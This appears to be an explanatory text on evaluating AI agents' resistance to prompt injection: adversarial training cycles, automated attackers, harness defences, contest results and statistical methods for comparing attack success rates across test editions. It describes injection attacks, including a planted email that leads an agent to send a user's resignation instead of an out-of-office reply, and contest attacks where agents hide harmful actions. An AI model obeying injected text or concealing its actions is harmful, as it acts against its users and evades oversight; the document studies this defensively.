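Suppose the attacker starts with fake billing notices. The developer trains the agent to ignore them, so the attacker switches to fake policy updates. The developer then trains the agent only on policy updates, and the agent gradually loses its resistance to billing notices, so the attacker switches back. The agent improves against the latest attack in every round but ends up no safer than at the start. Forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill during later training, causes this cycle.

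In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with a model's harness, the software that decides what the model sees and which tool calls go through. They adapted the harness to eight types of risk, one after another, and retested it on the first type after each stage. As they added more types, the ASR on the first one generally rose under all three methods they compared, though it fell at some stages.

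The usual remedy is an archive of old attacks. The developer includes some of them in every round of training and tests every new version on all of them. Reporting the ASR separately for each group of attacks is best, because in a large archive the agent could become vulnerable to one old group again without changing the average much. An archive also needs variety, because one that consists mostly of copies of two templates, like the attacks RLHammer produced, will protect against little else.

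Attackers benefit from archives too. OpenART's attacker stores the best attack of each kind it has found and builds new attacks from them. Without this archive, its attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by 3.9 percentage points.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI runs a loop of this kind for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the targeted agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the text several times before its final attempt. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

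In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it and looks for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. But it gives no success rates from before and after the training, so we can't tell how much the loop helped.

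GPT-Red is a later automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, Sol's average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.77%. If OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Sol, the 0.05% would mainly measure how well OpenAI had repaired known weaknesses.

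### Separating adaptation from testing

HASTE addresses this problem by using separate cases to improve a defence and to judge it. It starts with a description of a new attack, such as a research paper, and sometimes a few examples. In each round, one language model writes safety requirements and another revises the harness to meet them. A third writes new attacks, which the first two can't access while they work. The results guide the next round.

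For the final test, Xiong and colleagues used benchmark cases that had not been used in this process, and a different language model as the judge. On Agent-SafetyBench, the average ASR across four models was 51.4% with no defence, 35.8% when HASTE was given only a description of the attack, and 28.5% when it was also given examples. With examples, the share of suitable tasks that agents completed both safely and successfully rose from 44.5% to 58.4%.

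Fresh attacks seem to have been essential. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, HASTE without examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 54.0% with no defence to 26.0%. When it reused the first round's attacks in every later round, the ASR was 53.7%. Fixed cases can still help, though. Meta-Harness, a rival method that learns from a fixed set of real examples, reduced the average ASR on the full benchmark to 32.0%.

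The held-out cases came from the same benchmark as the examples, so they mostly test new cases of a familiar kind. Xiong and colleagues therefore also tried harnesses developed on Agent-SafetyBench against 93 cases from another benchmark, STAC. The average ASR was 8.2%, compared with 66.1% for undefended agents and 4.7% for harnesses developed on STAC itself. Most of the protection carried over, though individual results were unstable. On the full STAC benchmark, HASTE's ASR for Qwen3-8B averaged 28.5% over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points.

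### Why scores change between editions

Comparing the success rates of Gray Swan's two large contests can be misleading. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%, and the rate in the later contest was 3.2%. These similar rates don't show that agents had barely improved, because the models, scenarios and contestants had all changed, and attackers in the later contest also had to hide what they had done.

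The concealment requirement alone lowered ASR substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the requirement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published rates imply that about 2% of attempts caused the harmful action and a quarter of those met the requirement. If the next edition dropped it, Gemini's ASR would roughly double and Opus's would roughly quadruple, even though neither model had changed.

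The software around a model also affects ASR. OpenClaw and OpenCode, two of the programs in OpenART, both completed about 95% of ordinary tasks with GPT-5.5, but their ASRs were 85.6% and 100%, respectively. A stronger attacker can have an even larger effect, as it did on Gemini 3.8 Flash in the tests described earlier.

Different tests can even reverse a ranking. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for three versions of GPT-5.6 on a benchmark that allows up to 15 attempts. TechRepublic gives OpenAI's own results for the same models:

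| Model | ASR within 15 attempts | Average ASR in OpenAI's indirect tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol was the most robust of the three on one test and the least on the other. The differences in OpenAI's tests are small and could be due to chance, but nobody could have predicted from them that Luna would be more than twice as vulnerable as Sol elsewhere.

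Developers' published scores are especially hard to compare. A VentureBeat survey found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, with different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Keeping part of the test fixed

The most direct way to compare agents is to test them on a frozen snapshot, a complete saved copy of one edition of the test suite. The snapshot has to include the attacks, tools, stored data and scoring software, as well as the search results if an agent searches the web. Dong and colleagues saved their search results and reused them where they could when they tested Claude 4.5 models two months after the others. But like any fixed test, a snapshot can't show how agents cope with newer attacks.

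Anchor cases are old cases that the tester includes in the new edition to compare agents. HASTE does something similar when it chooses between successive versions of a harness. If it has examples, it tests every version on them and keeps the best. Otherwise, each round uses different attacks, so the scores aren't comparable and HASTE keeps the last version. Anchor cases must stay private, and there must be enough of them to give a reliable score.

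For tests that search for new attacks, the tester can instead keep the attacker fixed by using the same attacking model, instructions, stored strategies and query budget. The query budget is easy to overlook. On the benchmark quoted by Schneier on Security, Claude Opus 5 had an ASR of 2.0% within 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Comparing Sol's single-attempt rate with Opus's 15-attempt rate would make the two models look almost equally robust. A fixed attacker becomes outdated, so the tester should add a stronger one from time to time and run both for at least one edition.

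Finally, the tester can run old agents on the new edition. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the ASRs measured by the first and second editions. If the old agent is $a$ and the new one is $b$, then

$$R_2(b) - R_1(a) = \big[R_2(b) - R_2(a)\big] + \big[R_2(a) - R_1(a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the agents on the new edition, and the second is the difference between the editions for the old agent. Only $R_2(a)$ requires an extra run. The benchmark quoted by Schneier on Security includes an older model, GPT-5.5, in this way. GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 20.8% and Sol had 20.0%, so Sol barely improved on it in this test.

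### A worked example

Suppose that version 1 of the airline's agent had an ASR of 10% last year, and version 2 has an ASR of 20% on this year's edition. The airline no longer has version 1, so the tester can't run it again. But the tester still has an old agent from another company and runs it on the new edition without changing it:

| Agent | Last year's edition | This year's edition |
|---|---|---|
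| The airline's agent | 10% (version 1) | 20% (version 2) |
| Old agent, unchanged | 15% | 40% |

The ASR has doubled for the airline's agent but risen by a factor of about 2.7 for the old agent. If the new edition raised every agent's ASR by the same factor, version 1 would now have an ASR of about 27%, so version 2, at 20%, seems to be an improvement. Attacks succeeded against the airline's agent two-thirds as often as against the old agent last year, and half as often this year.

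Multiplying rates fails when they are high, because an agent that started at 50% would end up above 100%. Using the odds of a successful attack, $p/(1-p)$, avoids this problem. The old agent's odds rose by a factor of 3.8. Applying the same factor to version 1 gives a predicted ASR of about 30%, which leads to the same conclusion. Subtracting the old agent's 25-point rise from version 2's score would give an impossible ASR of −5%.

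The improvement is still uncertain. Relative to the old agent's ASR, the airline's ASR fell to 0.75 times its previous level. If each edition had 300 cases and all four results were independent, a rough 95% interval for this ratio would run from 0.45 to 1.25, so version 2 could be worse. Ruling that out would take more than 900 cases in each edition.

One old agent may also react unusually to the new attacks. Suppose a second old agent rises only from 12% to 15%. Judged by that agent's change, version 1 would now score 12.5%, and version 2 would be clearly worse. Testers should therefore run several old agents and report each one's results. Agents based on open-weight models are useful for this because the tester can keep a copy even if the developer withdraws the model.

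Anchor cases provide another check. Suppose that 100 of the 300 cases in the new edition come from the old one, and that the attacks succeed as follows:

| Agent | 100 anchor cases | 200 new cases | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 8% | 26% | 20% |
| Old agent | 15% | 52.5% | 40% |

The new cases raised the old agent's ASR by a factor of 3.5 and version 2's by a factor of 3.25. Since nobody has tuned the old agent, the simplest explanation is that the new cases are harder. Without the old agent's result, we might have suspected that the airline had overfitted version 2 to the old cases.

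### Cases gathered against one model

All these comparisons can go wrong if the tester collected the new cases by attacking one of the agents being compared. Suppose two agents are equally robust, and the tester attacks the first and keeps only the attacks that succeed. Some of those attacks succeeded by luck and will fail if the tester repeats them. Others exploit a weakness that only the first agent has. The first agent will therefore look weaker than the second. Rerunning every attack removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of weaknesses that only the first agent has.

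Dziemian and colleagues' set of 2,679 attacks illustrates the problem. Only 44 of them (1.6%) came from Claude Opus 4.5. The attack success rate against Opus on the whole set was 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 worked against Opus again, so they made up about a third or more of those successes.

Results on the same set suggest that Google's models improved. The ASR was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. The comparison is unfair to the older model, because up to 369 of the attacks were in the set because they had succeeded against it, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 369 worked again and we remove them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR on the rest would be about 36%, while Gemini 3 Pro's would be at most about 19%.

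Removing each model's own attacks can skew the comparison. Opus would no longer face the 44 attacks that had beaten it, which were among the strongest in the set, while every other model still would. A tester could instead find all the attacks by targeting a model outside the comparison. That model has to be robust, since the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Or the tester could run the same search, with the same budget, against every model and publish a table like Dziemian and colleagues', which shows how each model fares against the attacks found on each of the others.
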